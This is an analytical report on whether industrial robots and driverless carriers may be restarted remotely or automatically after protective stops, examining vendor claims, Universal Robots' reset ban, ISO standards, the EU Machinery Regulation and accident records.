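In the press release for its partnership with Kawasaki, Olis Robotics claims that customers can reduce troubleshooting and downtime costs "by up to 90%". The release gives no baseline, number of sites or method for the figure. The Robot Report attributed the claim to the companies, while Automation World repeated it without attribution. OEM Magazine's *Remote Monitoring and Recovery* is labeled as written by the supplier, and its summary presents the 90% as an aim. The figure in all three articles comes from the same announcement.

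A 90% cut in downtime is easy to reach for a single stop but much less plausible for a whole plant. Recovering an arm in 10 minutes instead of two hours cuts the downtime by 92%, and the cut would be even larger for Cox's overnight wait for a 10-minute repair. But remote recovery shortens only the stops that need no physical work on site. Sego's list of the most common causes of unplanned downtime in packaging cells includes misplaced products, operator error, and damaged grippers and suction cups, and someone has to go and replace a torn suction cup.

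In a 2017 survey cited by Food Engineering, ageing equipment also ranked first among the causes of unscheduled downtime, at 42%, ahead of operator error at 19% and too little time for maintenance at 13%. Advanced Technology Services, which sells maintenance, sponsored the survey, and it covers all kinds of factory equipment. Even so, if worn or broken parts cause half of a plant's lost hours, remote recovery can save at most the other half.

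*How ASH Industries Transformed Injection Molding with Real-Time Machine Data*, from another vendor, ECI Solutions, reports a more modest 10% fall in unplanned downtime at a plant that replaced manual records with automatic machine monitoring. The comparison is loose because the product is different and the seller chose the example. Still, the 10% is a result from one named plant, unlike "up to 90%", which is a maximum not tied to any plant.

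Claims about the cost of downtime vary even more. In Control Engineering's *How to slash downtime and empower automation with remote robotics*, Ryden says an hour of downtime costs a small business $500 and a car-industry supplier $1 million or more. In his packaging article, he says an hour can cost even a small company tens of thousands of dollars, at least 20 times the $500 figure. He gives no source for the figures in either article. The million-dollar figure also appears in Machine Design's *Can remote robot monitoring of robotic cells help labor shortages*, which is based on an interview with him.

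A white paper from Realtime Robotics, another vendor, does cite sources for its downtime figures, but they are old. It gives an average of $260,000 an hour across all industries, reported in 2016, and up to $50,000 a minute in car making, from a 2005 study. It calculates the cost of downtime as the number of products a cell makes in an hour times the value of each product. That overstates the loss for most cells that run at night, because a stopped cell uses no material and may be able to make the missing parts later. A stopped arm that feeds one milling machine also doesn't halt an assembly line.

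The uptime case doesn't depend on the large downtime costs. At $500 an hour, the illustrative cell that stops every 4 hours would lose about $3,900 a night without remote recovery, and the cell that stops every 24 hours would lose about $1,200. A plant can fairly easily replace these guesses with its own data by logging how often the cell stops, how long each stop lasts, and whether the person who went in had to touch anything.

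### Fleets with remote operators

Warehouse fleets already have remote staff on call, and operate on a scale that makes the staffing affordable. Plus One Robotics, whose users include UPS, FedEx and DHL, makes vision software for arms that pick parcels. When the software's confidence in its next pick is too low, it alerts a remote "crew chief", who looks at the same image and chooses the parcel. Erik Nieves, the company's chief executive, says in Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* that this usually takes about six seconds. An arm working at the 25 picks a minute that his customers expect would pick two or three parcels in that time. "When a robot stops, seldom is it broken," he says, and usually the software just can't work out what to do next.

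With interruptions that short, one person can cover many robots. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, an operator describes controlling 20 or more at once. *Plus One Robotics does the heavy lifting*, published by the company's business partner Intel RealSense, claims up to 50.

In Japan, robots made by Telexistence restock shelves in more than 300 convenience stores. About 60 workers in Manila watch the robots around the clock and step in about 4% of the time, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, which summarises reporting by Rest of World. When a robot drops a can, a worker may put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to make the robot pick it up, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the philippines*.

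The workers each earn $250 to $315 a month. Their combined wages come to $50 to $63 per store per month for round-the-clock cover. If they work 40 hours a week, about 14 of them are on duty at any time, or one for every 21 stores. That is close to the crew chief's 20 robots, so the ratio does not look made up for marketing.

Vecna Robotics, which makes self-driving forklifts and similar carriers, publishes the most figures. Its *24/7/365 Monitoring and Support* advertises 99.9% uptime, with local help needed for less than 1% of operating time. MarketScale's *Pivotal Orchestration* reports that the company's command centre resolves 96% of unusual cases remotely. Vecna's Michael Bearman tells Achelpohl in *Say goodbye to 'robot wranglers'* that the robots run without any help 95% of the time. If they need help the other 5% of the time, Vecna must count most of that time as uptime to reach 99.9%.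 None of these sources explains how its figures were calculated, so a buyer would need to ask what each percentage is a percentage of.

The larger difficulty is that most of these interventions do not clear a safety stop. A crew chief answers a question about an image, and the agent in Bearman's example types in a barcode that the scanner could not read. Neither resets anything, and in neither case was the robot waiting because it had detected a possible danger to a person. Vecna says that its staff deal with "false sensor readings" and drive robots past obstacles that prevent automatic recovery, which is closer to the disputed cases. If a reading came from a sensor that protects people, the remote staff have to judge correctly that it was false.

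Fleets therefore show that remote staffing is affordable and quick, but they offer much less evidence on whether remote staff can safely clear protective stops. They also don't support removing people altogether. Nieves told Robotics & Automation News (2025) that people should step in remotely and only for exceptions, but he thinks a fully dark warehouse would work for about two days before some new packaging stopped it. Plus One keeps some interventions out of its training data so that its model does not learn to handle problems it should leave alone. If a box bursts, for example, the robot could start putting the loose contents on the conveyor one by one, but the sorting machines downstream can only handle parcels.

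### Fewer trips into the robot's reach

Remote recovery can also be safer, because nobody has to approach the robot if a camera shows that nothing needs touching. Anyone who walks up to a stopped arm to see what is wrong enters the space where it can hurt them. The arm may still have power and a heavy part in its gripper, and at night the person is probably tired and alone. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes workers who died after going into that space to fetch parts or clear scrap.

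In the example cell that stops every 4 hours, remote recovery would replace up to 720 trips over 250 nights. The argument applies in staffed buildings too. At a clothing retailer described in Vision Systems Design's *AI-Driven Robots Handle High-Speed Logistics Sorting and Depalletizing*, workers kept shutting robots down to straighten packages by hand until remote crew chiefs took over that task. The article describes the change as a gain in output, but workers should also have had to reach near the grippers less often.

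This only holds if the remote technician makes the trip unnecessary. When a part has jammed or a suction cup has torn, someone still has to go in, and a second person elsewhere can now start the arm. An alert can prompt both of them to respond to the same stop. At Precision Cobotics' customer, people at the plant were puzzling over the arm while the integrator was preparing to restart it, and some of them may well have been standing next to it. Before anyone goes near the arm, they need to be able to block remote commands in a way the remote technician cannot undo.

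Olis Robotics responds to safety worries by saying that its system always obeys the limits set in the robot's controller, including those on speed, acceleration and joint range. That addresses the fear that a remote operator might override the settings on site. But an arm moving within its limits can still hit someone, and the technician has to rely on the cameras and on knowing who is in the building to judge whether the cell is empty.

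Staff schedules are a poor guide to when machines are running. On the evening that Michigan Public visited Greenwald's shop, an employee switched off the lights at 5:30 and the workers went home. The reporter stayed in the dark to listen to the machines, which were still running.

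## The case for requiring a person to reset the robot

The main rule on human reset is in ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. When a safeguard such as a light curtain stops a machine, the machine must stay stopped until it is safe to restart. If the designer's risk assessment calls for it, a person must also confirm the reset by hand.

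SICK's *sBot Stop* (2019), the manual for a robot safety system, requires a manual reset after an emergency stop but allows either a manual or an automatic reset after a protective stop. Supporters of human reset therefore have to show why a person should also reset the robot after a protective stop.

### The conditions for a manual reset

The current edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), replaced one from 2015. In Europe, conflicting national standards had to be withdrawn by May 2026, according to the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Safety of machinery* (2023). IBF's *New Standard EN ISO 13849-1:2023* shows that the clause on manual reset has moved from 5.2.2 to 5.2.2.3. The clause's content seems to have changed little. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes the requirements as familiar and mentions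 one clarification, about the signal from the reset button, so the 2015 wording is still a reasonable guide to the other conditions.

The first condition is that the reset uses a separate device that a person operates by hand. This keeps events such as a gate swinging shut or the power coming back on from causing a reset. The device must also belong to the safety-related part of the control system and be reliable enough not to weaken the safeguard it resets. Otherwise, a faulty relay could clear a stop that a light curtain had correctly triggered.

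The reset must also be deliberate, to guard against accidental presses and buttons that stay pressed. Under the 2015 wording, the reset took effect only when the person released the button, so a jammed or taped-down button could not trigger it. According to DGUV, the new edition requires a monitored change in the signal, which can come from either pressing or releasing the button. A taped-down button still cannot trigger a reset, because its signal never changes. PLCnext, the documentation for a line of industrial controllers, adds that an operator must intend the request.

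Third, the reset must not move the machine, so one mistaken press cannot start it. This protection depends on a pause before the start command. A script that sends "unlock protective stop" and then "play" right after it keeps the commands separate but gives nobody time to notice a mistake.

The fourth condition is that all safety functions and safeguards are working. If a forklift has disabled a scanner, the reset should fail until someone repairs the scanner. A control system can often check this better than a person, since a failed sensor may look the same as a working one.

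The last condition is that the reset button must be outside the danger zone, in a safe place with a good view of the zone, so that the person pressing the button can check that nobody is inside. This guards against a technician resetting the machine from within its reach, or from outside while a colleague is still in the zone. SICK asks for a complete view of the hazardous area.

Many cells have corners that nobody can see from the reset button. For these, the standard requires a special procedure. In its example, a person presses one button inside the danger zone, then walks out and presses a second within a limited time. If the first button is in the right place, the person has to walk past the hidden area to reach it. Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* also mentions sloping surfaces that stop people from standing in the hidden spots and sensors that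 detect anyone who does, but describes them as impractical or too expensive in large or dusty areas. The two-button method is still current. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft standard on spaces that people can enter with their whole body, has a section on a time-limited reset in sequence.

A remote technician has the most trouble meeting this condition, because a desk in another city is hard to describe as "a safe position with a good view." A camera above the cell may show more than a person can see from the button, but it can have blind spots too, and no one is on site to check them.

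The 2023 edition also has a new clause on remote access. According to DGUV, designers must limit remote access by default so that it cannot endanger unnoticed people in the hazard zone. The clause addresses the same danger as the rule about the view, but it does not ban remote access. The standard for robot cells, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), has its own clauses on remote control and takes precedence where the two differ.

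### Why the program is a poor judge

A robot's programmer assumes that the part will be in its tray, the gripper will be holding what the settings describe, and nothing else will be in the way. A protective stop is evidence that one of these assumptions was wrong or that the robot has a fault, and the program usually can't determine which. If the programmer had expected brackets to be out of place, the program would include a step for finding them, and the arm would not have pressed down until the force limit stopped it. Protective stops therefore tend to happen in situations the programmer didn't plan for, and a rule in the same program for when to carry on is likely to miss those situations too.

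A person at the cell can use information that the program never had. They can see that the gripper has come down on a bracket rather than a hand, hear a joint grinding, or wonder why a cleaner's trolley is parked by the fence.

Wrongly restarting a robot can also cost far more than wrongly leaving it stopped. Leaving a harmless stop alone for eight hours costs $4,000 at $500 an hour, the lower of the downtime figures that vendors quote. If a serious injury is counted, for illustration, as a $4 million loss, restarting at once is worthwhile only if the chance of causing one is below 1 in 1,000. The chance may well be lower than that in a locked, empty building, so the comparison doesn't settle whether a person should have to reset the robot. But someone has to estimate that chance, and a program can't do so if it doesn't know whether the building is empty.

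An arm that restarts automatically can press against the same person a second time. Supporters of automatic restart can reply that the force limit still works after a reset, but it stops the arm only once contact has been made. A person whose hand is trapped under the gripper needs the arm to stay still or move away, and a restart could make it continue its interrupted movement.

The argument is much weaker for stops that the designer foresaw. A MiR carrier that waits for its scanner's zone to clear is following a test that engineers chose in advance for that kind of stop. The 2023 edition requires such planning. According to DGUV, the definition of each safety function must now include the conditions that permit a restart.

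### Universal Robots' ban on automatic reset

ISO's manual reset clause applies when a safeguard stops the machine. Universal Robots' unlock command clears stops that the controller triggers itself. The company's own rule for these stops applies even when a risk assessment is favourable.

Universal Robots prohibits automatic reset of protective stops on all its robots, in a service note written in 2020 and last revised in August 2025. The company requires trained staff to find the cause of every stop. Operation may resume only through "a deliberate action by a user", after that person has inspected the cause and acted on it. If an integrator or a customer's programmer has already set up automatic reset, the company requires the program to be corrected immediately. It also considers any application with daily protective stops wrongly designed.

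Universal Robots' *Ignoring Robot Stops* says that after a collision, someone must remove the obstacle and make sure operators are out of the way before the robot resumes. If there was no collision, it says the robot is working too close to its limits and someone should reduce the load on it, for instance by lowering its acceleration.

Owners who ignore protective stops risk losing their warranty. Universal Robots calls this "abuse" in its manual and "misuse" in the service note, and says in both that it voids the warranty. The service note adds that misuse can also void product certifications. But elsewhere the note says only that resetting without fixing the root cause "can" void the warranty, so an owner would have some grounds to dispute losing it. The company's *Preventive Measures*, which covers the newer generation of software, repeats the ban almost word for word, with "robot stops"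 in place of "protective stops".

The company's main reason is that automatic reset hides faults. A worn joint might cause one stop a week, then one a day, then five a day. A person who has to walk over each time will soon complain. If a script clears each stop in ten seconds, the robot loses less than a minute of production a day, which nobody will notice in the output figures. Five stops a day is also far too few to trigger the controller's warning, which takes 50 in eight hours. The first obvious sign of wear may be the joint failing, possibly with someone nearby.

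A better script could report every stop and leave the second one in a week for a person to clear. That would address the company's complaint that "no one will see the protective stop", if somebody read the reports. It would still break the rule, because the script would clear the first stop before anyone had looked into it. It would also remove much of the pressure to find the cause, since a stop that idles a machine until morning gets more attention than a line in a report.

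People can hide faults as well. Universal Robots says faults go unseen both when resets are automatic and when staff reset a stop without asking why it happened. A night guard who presses the button whenever a light flashes does no more to uncover a worn joint than a script does. The company's argument therefore supports having a competent person review each stop, rather than just having someone press the button.

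Universal Robots has an interest in how stops are explained. The service note lists five possible causes: bad programming, wrong settings, overloading, contact with something, and a part that has worn out early "due to misuse". All of them can be blamed on the customer or the integrator, although the company's page on frequent stops also mentions hardware failure in a joint. Banning automatic reset protects a manufacturer from warranty claims as well as protecting people from injury. The safety reasoning still holds, because a hidden fault is just as dangerous if the manufacturer is responsible for it.

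The same company supplies the unlock command. In principle, the command is compatible with the ban, since a technician can inspect the cell, fix the problem and then unlock the arm from a laptop. But the company relies on its documentation to prevent the use it prohibits. A plant manager who takes over a cell from an integrator may not know that a script has been clearing stops for years, or that the warranty may be void.

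### Who counts as a user

Whether remote recovery breaks the company's rule depends partly on who can perform "a deliberate action by a user".

| Who resets the robot | A deliberate action after this stop? | Can they find the cause? | Can they remove an obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician at the cell | Yes | Usually, by inspecting the robot | Usually |
| Remote technician | Yes | Often, from video and logs | Only if moving the arm is enough |
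| Script | No | Only a cause its author anticipated | No |
| AI agent acting alone | Disputable | Sometimes, from the data it receives | Only if moving the arm is enough |

A trained remote technician can qualify as the user who resets the robot, because the rule doesn't say where the user must be. A technician can remotely diagnose and correct a stop caused by excessive acceleration. Resetting remotely is harder after a collision, because somebody has to remove the obstacle and make sure people are out of the way. A technician who sees a dented bin on video has found the cause but hasn't yet acted on it, so restarting the robot then would break the rule even though a person sent the command.

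A script that resets the robot does not meet the requirement for a human reset. Its author acted deliberately in writing it, but did so before the stop and could not have inspected the cause. Universal Robots also explicitly prohibits automatic reset. Having someone press a button on their phone makes the reset deliberate, but doesn't ensure that they review the cause first. A technician who approves the reset without opening the video is doing what the company warns staff against.

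An AI agent is a less obvious case because it might read the error log, examine a camera image and give a reason for restarting. The word "user" doesn't completely exclude an agent, because ISO's robot-cell standard describes the user as the entity responsible for using the robot. That entity can be a company, and a company could claim that the agent acts on its behalf. ISO 13849-1 gives little help. IBF shows that the new edition dropped the separate definition of "manual reset", and DGUV notes that the software section has no specific requirements for AI.

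Elsewhere in the service note, however, Universal Robots assigns the review to "trained personnel", which ordinarily means people. If an agent clears a stop and no person looks at it, the fault is as hidden from staff as it would be with a script. The more natural reading is therefore that an agent acting alone performs an automatic reset. An agent could still collect evidence and suggest a cause, as long as a trained person reviews the stop and decides whether to resume.

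### Harmless stops that keep coming back

The best reply from those who prioritize uptime is that some stops are harmless and recur even in a well-designed cell. Parts vary, suppliers change their packaging, and trays arrive slightly bent. Sending someone in at 2 a.m. to check a bent tray, when the same thing has already happened nine times that month, does not make anyone safer.

Supporters of human reset answer that when a stop keeps recurring for a known reason, someone can fix the cause. Many of the fixes in the service note are small. A two-channel door switch can stop the robot if its signals arrive more than 48 milliseconds apart, and the company recommends setting external devices to 20 milliseconds. A program that waits for a signal between two fast movements can make the arm brake too sharply, which a command for a gentler stop prevents. Loose terminals and a vibrating mounting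 surface can also cause stops. Someone who sees only the warning might think any of these stops is harmless.

Variation in parts needs a different fix, because the programmer can't control what the supplier sends. The company suggests using the robot's force command at pick-up positions, so that the arm yields where it would otherwise press too hard. The program could then detect that a bracket is out of place, back away and move on to the next one. If the programmer has planned for a bent tray, it no longer has to cause a protective stop that needs a reset.

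Engineers can also look for such problems before the night shift. The service note describes a test in which they temporarily lower the force limit and run the production program. The arm then stops at movements that were already close to the normal limit, and the engineers correct those movements and restore the original setting. The test finds these problems while people are there to fix them, but it won't reveal problems that arise later, such as a bent tray.

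Remote recovery is still useful, however, when the causes of stops are being fixed. In the illustrative 12-hour night, ten-minute remote recoveries kept the cell that stops every 4 hours running for 11.5 hours. To match that with no recovery at, all, the cell would have to stop 35 times less often, averaging about 140 running hours between stops, or one stop every 12 nights. A cell that stops once in 24 running hours, about every second night, would pass the company's test of not stopping daily and still lose 2.6 hours a night.

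Remote recovery helps most in the cells that the company considers wrongly designed. Clearing their protective stops remotely may keep production going until an engineer can correct the design, provided a trained person reviews each stop. If the same stops are still happening months later, the plant is using remote recovery to avoid fixing the design.

Strict reset rules can also encourage people to bypass them. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat safety functions, and to consider early whether people can work with those functions in practice. Staff who have to drive in at night because of a mistimed door switch have a strong motive to write the script that Universal Robots prohibits.

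## The case for allowing remote restart under conditions

Supporters of conditional remote restart care more about whether the danger has gone than about where the technician is. They also want a person or a reliable device to have checked this.

European law is close to this position. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III, which lists the safety requirements for new machines, does not require a person to stand beside a robot before it restarts, but a network command alone would not meet those requirements.

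### Restarting a fixed arm

Under section 1.2.3, a machine may start only through the "voluntary actuation" of a control provided for that purpose. The same rule covers restarting after a stoppage, "whatever the cause". Machinery in automatic mode is an exception and may restart "without intervention, provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation".

The general rule covers a restart by a remote technician who clicks "play", but a restart by a script that sends the same command has to fall under the exception, because nobody decided to restart the robot on that occasion. The same is probably true of a restart by an AI agent acting alone, since the Regulation defines an operator as a person.

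The Regulation does not define "hazardous situation", but it defines a hazard as a potential source of injury and an exposed person as anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone. The natural reading is that a restart leads to a hazardous situation if the arm starts moving while someone is within its reach, even if it never touches them. On that reading, an integrator would need to show more than that the building is empty on most nights. A sensor that blocks starting while someone is in the cell would make a stronger case, because it prevents the situation instead of assuming that it will be rare. Some judgement about probability remains because no sensor is perfect, and the Regulation allows for the possibility that designers cannot meet every objective in full with current technology.

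Two other rules limit what a script may do. Releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine by itself, only permit a restart. The machine must not start unexpectedly when a lost network connection returns. For example, a technician might send "play" just as the connection drops, and the command might reach the arm 20 minutes later, when a cleaner is in the cell. A recovery system has to discard old commands to prevent this.

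Under Section 1.2.2, the operator must be able to ensure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent the machine from starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a sound or light signal before it starts, and people in the zone must have time to leave or a way to prevent the start.

A desk in another city presumably counts as a control position if someone can start the arm from it. Cameras could then meet the first condition, provided they cover the whole danger zone. That makes the condition more flexible than the reset rule in ISO 13849-1, which concerns the view from the button's location.

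If the control system prevents the robot from starting while someone is in its area, nobody has to check the area first. SICK's *Operating Instructions* (2022) describe a safety radar that could do part of this job. It can automatically allow a restart once a set time has passed since it last detected motion in the area it protects. The integrator would still have to make sure that the radar detects someone who is trapped or keeping still.

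A warning signal is a poor substitute after a protective stop. A person whose hand is trapped under the gripper can hear the signal but can't leave, so they need a stop button within reach.

The Regulation also helps when two people respond to the same stop. Using one control position must disable the others, except for their stop controls. Machines must have power isolators, and these must be lockable if reconnecting the power could endanger someone. An employee who goes in to free a part can padlock the power off, and a remote technician can't turn it back on.

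Even if the Regulation allows an automatic restart, the robot's maker may prohibit it, as Universal Robots does for protective stops. The Regulation defines intended use as use that follows the instructions, so an integrator who automates the unlock command is not using the arm as its maker intended. The conditions in sections 1.2.2 and 1.2.3 also concern people in the danger zone, while much of the company's argument is about worn joints and other hidden faults, which checking that the cell is empty would not detect.

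But the Regulation also makes it harder for the company to rely on a written ban. Manufacturers have to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse and use design measures before warnings. These principles also apply to partly completed machinery, including bare arms. Universal Robots prohibited automatic reset in 2020, so it can hardly argue that it did not foresee customers using it. For arms it sells after January 2027, it may have to make automatic unlocking harder as well as forbid it.

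### Restarting a carrier

Wheeled carriers must meet the general rules and a further set for mobile machinery. Under the Regulation, a machine is autonomous and mobile if it can carry out its essential safety functions as it travels and works, without an operator constantly involved. An arm on a self-driving base presumably counts as mobile machinery, while an arm bolted to the floor does not, so a firm that uses both kinds can't write one restart procedure for all its arms.

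Section 3.2.4 gives these machines, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a supervisor receive information and send a few orders from a distance. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The system must allow those actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, "directly or indirectly", and the protective devices are working. The supervisor can therefore use a camera feed to meet the visibility requirement, but not an error log.

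A carrier's supervisor may give only a few orders. Loading a program is not one of them, although Universal Robots' newer interface lets a remote sender load a different program and run it.

The carrier also has to perform its safety functions by itself even when a supervisor gives it an order. If someone is standing in front of it when the supervisor presses start, the scanner should still keep it from moving. The supervisor's view is a check in addition to the scanner.

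The table sets the two groups of rules side by side.

| | Fixed arm | Autonomous carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic restart | Allowed in automatic mode if no hazardous situation results | The same, and the carrier must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or both |
| Start by a remote person | Allowed if the person can ensure that the danger zone is empty or the control system blocks unsafe starts; otherwise a warning must come first | Allowed only with a direct or indirect view of the machine's movement and working area, and with protective devices working |
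| Other remote orders | No fixed list | Stop, or move to a safe position and state |

A carrier may resume by itself with nobody watching, but a supervisor needs a view of the area to restart it. This is probably because the two restarts follow different events. A carrier that stops for a pedestrian can resume when its scanner shows that the pedestrian has gone. It needs a supervisor when something has happened that its own sensors can't resolve, so a person has to look at the area before restarting it.

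Even a carrier that resumes by itself needs supervision, and it must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. The Regulation describes this supervision as "non permanent", so nobody has to watch a screen all night. But the system must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. An employee at home with a phone might be enough, as long as they can see the area before starting anything.

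The Regulation defines the supervisor as "a person responsible for the supervision of autonomous mobile machinery". It doesn't say "natural person", meaning a human being, as its definition of a professional user does. A company is a legal person, so a fleet operator could claim to be the supervisor and have software watch the working area, though that reading is strained because the supervisor has to be able to see the area. An AI agent is neither kind of person, so it can't be the supervisor, but the definition doesn't stop it from sorting alerts and showing the supervisor the right camera.

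### What has changed since 2023

The EU has not changed the restart rules since it adopted them. A correction in July 2023 moved the Regulation's application date from 14 to 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The consolidated version of 29 May 2026 added emergency procedures for supplying important goods in a crisis but did not change the sections on starting, control positions or supervision. Machines placed on the market before 20 January 2027 under the old Machinery Directive can stay on sale, so robots designed to the older rules will be running at night for years.

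A later amendment, published in July 2026, matters more for AI because it exempts machinery from the direct application of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment covers AI that acts as a safety component of a machine, which could include software that decides whether a cell is empty. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), how well this works will depend on what the Commission writes. An integrator who designs such a system in 2027 may have to change it the following year.

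### Automatic restart of driverless trucks

Standards turn the Regulation's general conditions into distances, speeds and tests. For wheeled carriers, the main standard is ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023). It defines automatic restart as a truck resuming operation without outside input. The case for conditional restart rests mainly on an accompanying note, which adds that the truck starts only after the conditions that stopped it have cleared.

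The standard defines several types of zone where trucks drive. An operating zone is the defined area where a truck works. Parts of it are operating hazard zones, where a truck could injure someone, for example under a low clearance or where it picks up a load. A restricted zone is enclosed to keep out unauthorised people, and a confined zone is enclosed to keep out everyone. A dark warehouse with a locked door might be any of these, depending on who can unlock it.

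The free preview of the standard includes these definitions but only the title of the clause "Avoidance of automatic restart". An annex in the Slovak edition, published by the national standards office ÚNMS SR, links that clause to the old Directive's requirements on starting and on power failure, so the clause probably covers trucks whose power comes back as well as trucks that have stopped for an obstacle.

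TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020* (2021), a testing company's guide to the previous edition of the standard, reproduces part of a table on zones. One row covers trucks whose detection of people is temporarily switched off in places with more than 500 mm of clearance. Such a truck may travel at no more than 0.3 metres per second, and the area needs floor markings or extra warnings. The truck may restart automatically without detecting people if it has more than 500 mm of free space on at least one side or ahead, and if a risk assessment finds this acceptable.

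The thinking seems to be that a person with half a metre of space can step away from a truck moving at a fraction of walking speed. Anyone can check that space with a tape measure, but the condition assumes that the person is awake and able to move.

The guide's other row covers a truck at full speed with its detection switched on, and the entry under "automatic restart permitted" is "no". Yet MiR's carriers resume by themselves after a scanner stop. The mobile robot in ManualsHive's *Chapter 2*, part of an Omron manual, also resumes by itself after waiting at least two seconds following a laser-triggered stop. The guide may contain an error, or the entry may have a narrower meaning than it appears to. Designers should check the current edition before relying on either row.

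ISO 3691-4 is less useful for remote starts because it excludes remotely controlled trucks. An automatic truck that someone occasionally restarts remotely presumably still counts as a driverless truck, but the Regulation's supervision rules address that situation more directly.

### Remote control of robot cells

The relevant standard for fixed arms is ISO 10218-2:2025. It has clauses on restarting, one on local and remote control, and one on local control, remote control and single-point-of-control, which IDEC lists among the new sections. The free preview gives only their titles, so an integrator has to buy the standard to find out exactly what a remote start requires.

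An annex to the European edition of ISO 10218-2 matches the standard's sections on the restart interlock and on single-point-of-control to the old Directive's requirement on starting. Single-point-of-control means that only one control station can start the robot at a time. The annex lists the remote control clause under other headings, and matches one part of it to the choice of operating mode. This suggests that switching to remote control doesn't exempt a start command from the interlock that applies to a local start. A list of clause numbers is weak evidence, however, and the wording of the clauses could add exceptions.

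Compliance with the standard may not settle the legal question in 2027 either. The annex offers a "presumption of conformity" with the old Directive once the EU has cited the standard under it, which means authorities assume that a cell built to the standard meets the matching legal requirements. The introduction to the final draft of the truck standard, ISO (2023), also refers to the old Directive. An integrator should check whether the EU has cited either standard under the Regulation before relying on it for a new machine.

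### Who decides that a restart is safe

Supporters of mandatory human reset can object that "no hazardous situation" is too loose a test. The integrator decides whether a cell passes, and the integrator's customer wants the cell to keep running. The European Union explains in the Regulation's introduction that conformity assessment should remain solely the manufacturer's obligation, because the manufacturer knows the design best. A plant that builds a cell for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so it can judge for itself whether an automatic restart is safe, even though it saves money by allowing one.

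National authorities can order a manufacturer to correct or withdraw an unsafe machine, and member states must set penalties. But the authorities investigate when they have reason to suspect a risk, which may be after someone has been hurt. Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning face stricter rules, including a special assessment procedure. Those rules don't cover an ordinary script that clears stops, even if it is more dangerous.

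The integrator's risk assessment may also become outdated. It might find that nobody enters the cell after 6 p.m., and then the plant hires a night cleaner. The integrator does not know this, and the plant manager may not know that the restart rule depended on an empty building. The change matters much less if the system relies on a sensor in the cell.

Changes to the cell can require a new conformity assessment. If a plant adds a restart script that the manufacturer didn't plan for, and the script creates a risk that requires a new protective device and changes to the safety control system, the Regulation treats this as a substantial modification. Whoever makes the modification must carry out the assessment even if they leave out the device, because the test is whether the change requires one. A maintenance engineer adding a short script is unlikely to think of this.

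Requiring a manual reset also relies on the integrator's judgement. Under ISO 13849-1, the need for one depends on a risk assessment, which the integrator carries out. The integrator also chooses where to put the button and decides whether the view from it is good enough. The objection is to letting an interested party decide without outside review, and it applies to both approaches.

A more precise rule would help with both. It could replace the integrator's promise that no hazardous situation will arise with a list giving each kind of stop, the evidence required before a restart, and the device or person that provides it. An inspector can test whether "the scanner's zone has been clear for two seconds", but not whether "the cell should be empty at night".

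### What it costs to have someone look

Operators who want fewer people on the night shift object to the visibility rule. They say that if someone has to look before every restart, the plant still needs a night worker, only at a screen instead of on the floor.

The cost depends on how much of that person's time the robots use. The illustrative cell that stops every 4 hours needs about three recoveries in a 12-hour night, or half an hour of work at 10 minutes each. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, a dedicated remote technician costs $360 a night, or $90,000 over 250 nights, and is idle for more than 11 hours each night.

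A technician may still be worth the cost. Remote recovery gave this cell 7.7 more running hours a night than no recovery, so the technician's shift pays for itself if an hour of running is worth about $47. The more reliable cell, which stops once in 24 running hours, gained only 2.5 hours, so an hour would have to be worth $144. At $500 an hour, a technician is easily worth the cost for either cell. A shop making cheap parts on a reliable cell might do better to leave it stopped until morning.

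If ten cells that each stop every 4 hours shared one technician, they would keep that person busy for about five hours of the night, at a cost of $36 per cell. Large fleet operators such as Vecna already have remote staff on duty, so the rule adds little to their wage bill, although they may need more cameras to show each carrier's working area. Small firms bear most of the cost unless they buy the service from an integrator that monitors many sites.

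The rule also does not require anyone to stay awake, because a carrier that needs a supervisor can remain stopped until one checks the camera feed. An on-call employee who takes 30 minutes to wake up and open the feed is still much faster than one who has to drive in.

A fixed arm has another option, because section 1.2.2 lets the control system prevent unsafe starts instead of having someone check the zone. The plant then pays for sensors instead of wages, and it has to show that the sensors cover every place where a person could be, including the space behind the milling machine.

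## Whether a person's check before restart prevents injuries

Paying someone to check a robot before it restarts makes sense only if the check prevents injuries. Supporters of mandatory human reset assume it does, while supporters of remote recovery say that walking up to the robot is dangerous. Accident records could in principle show whether these checks prevent injuries, but they rarely include what made the robot start.

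### What the accident records count

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identifies 41 deaths over 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the person. Layne found the cases by searching a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then reading each description to confirm that a robot was involved.

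Maintenance was mentioned in 24 of the descriptions, and 17 of those included the kind of work. In 12 of the 17, the person who died was unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. So at least 29% of the 41 people died doing the kind of work needed when a robot stops. The true share is probably higher, because the older descriptions often lack detail. Maintenance appears in 42% of the descriptions up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones, and Layne attributes the increase partly to better record-keeping.

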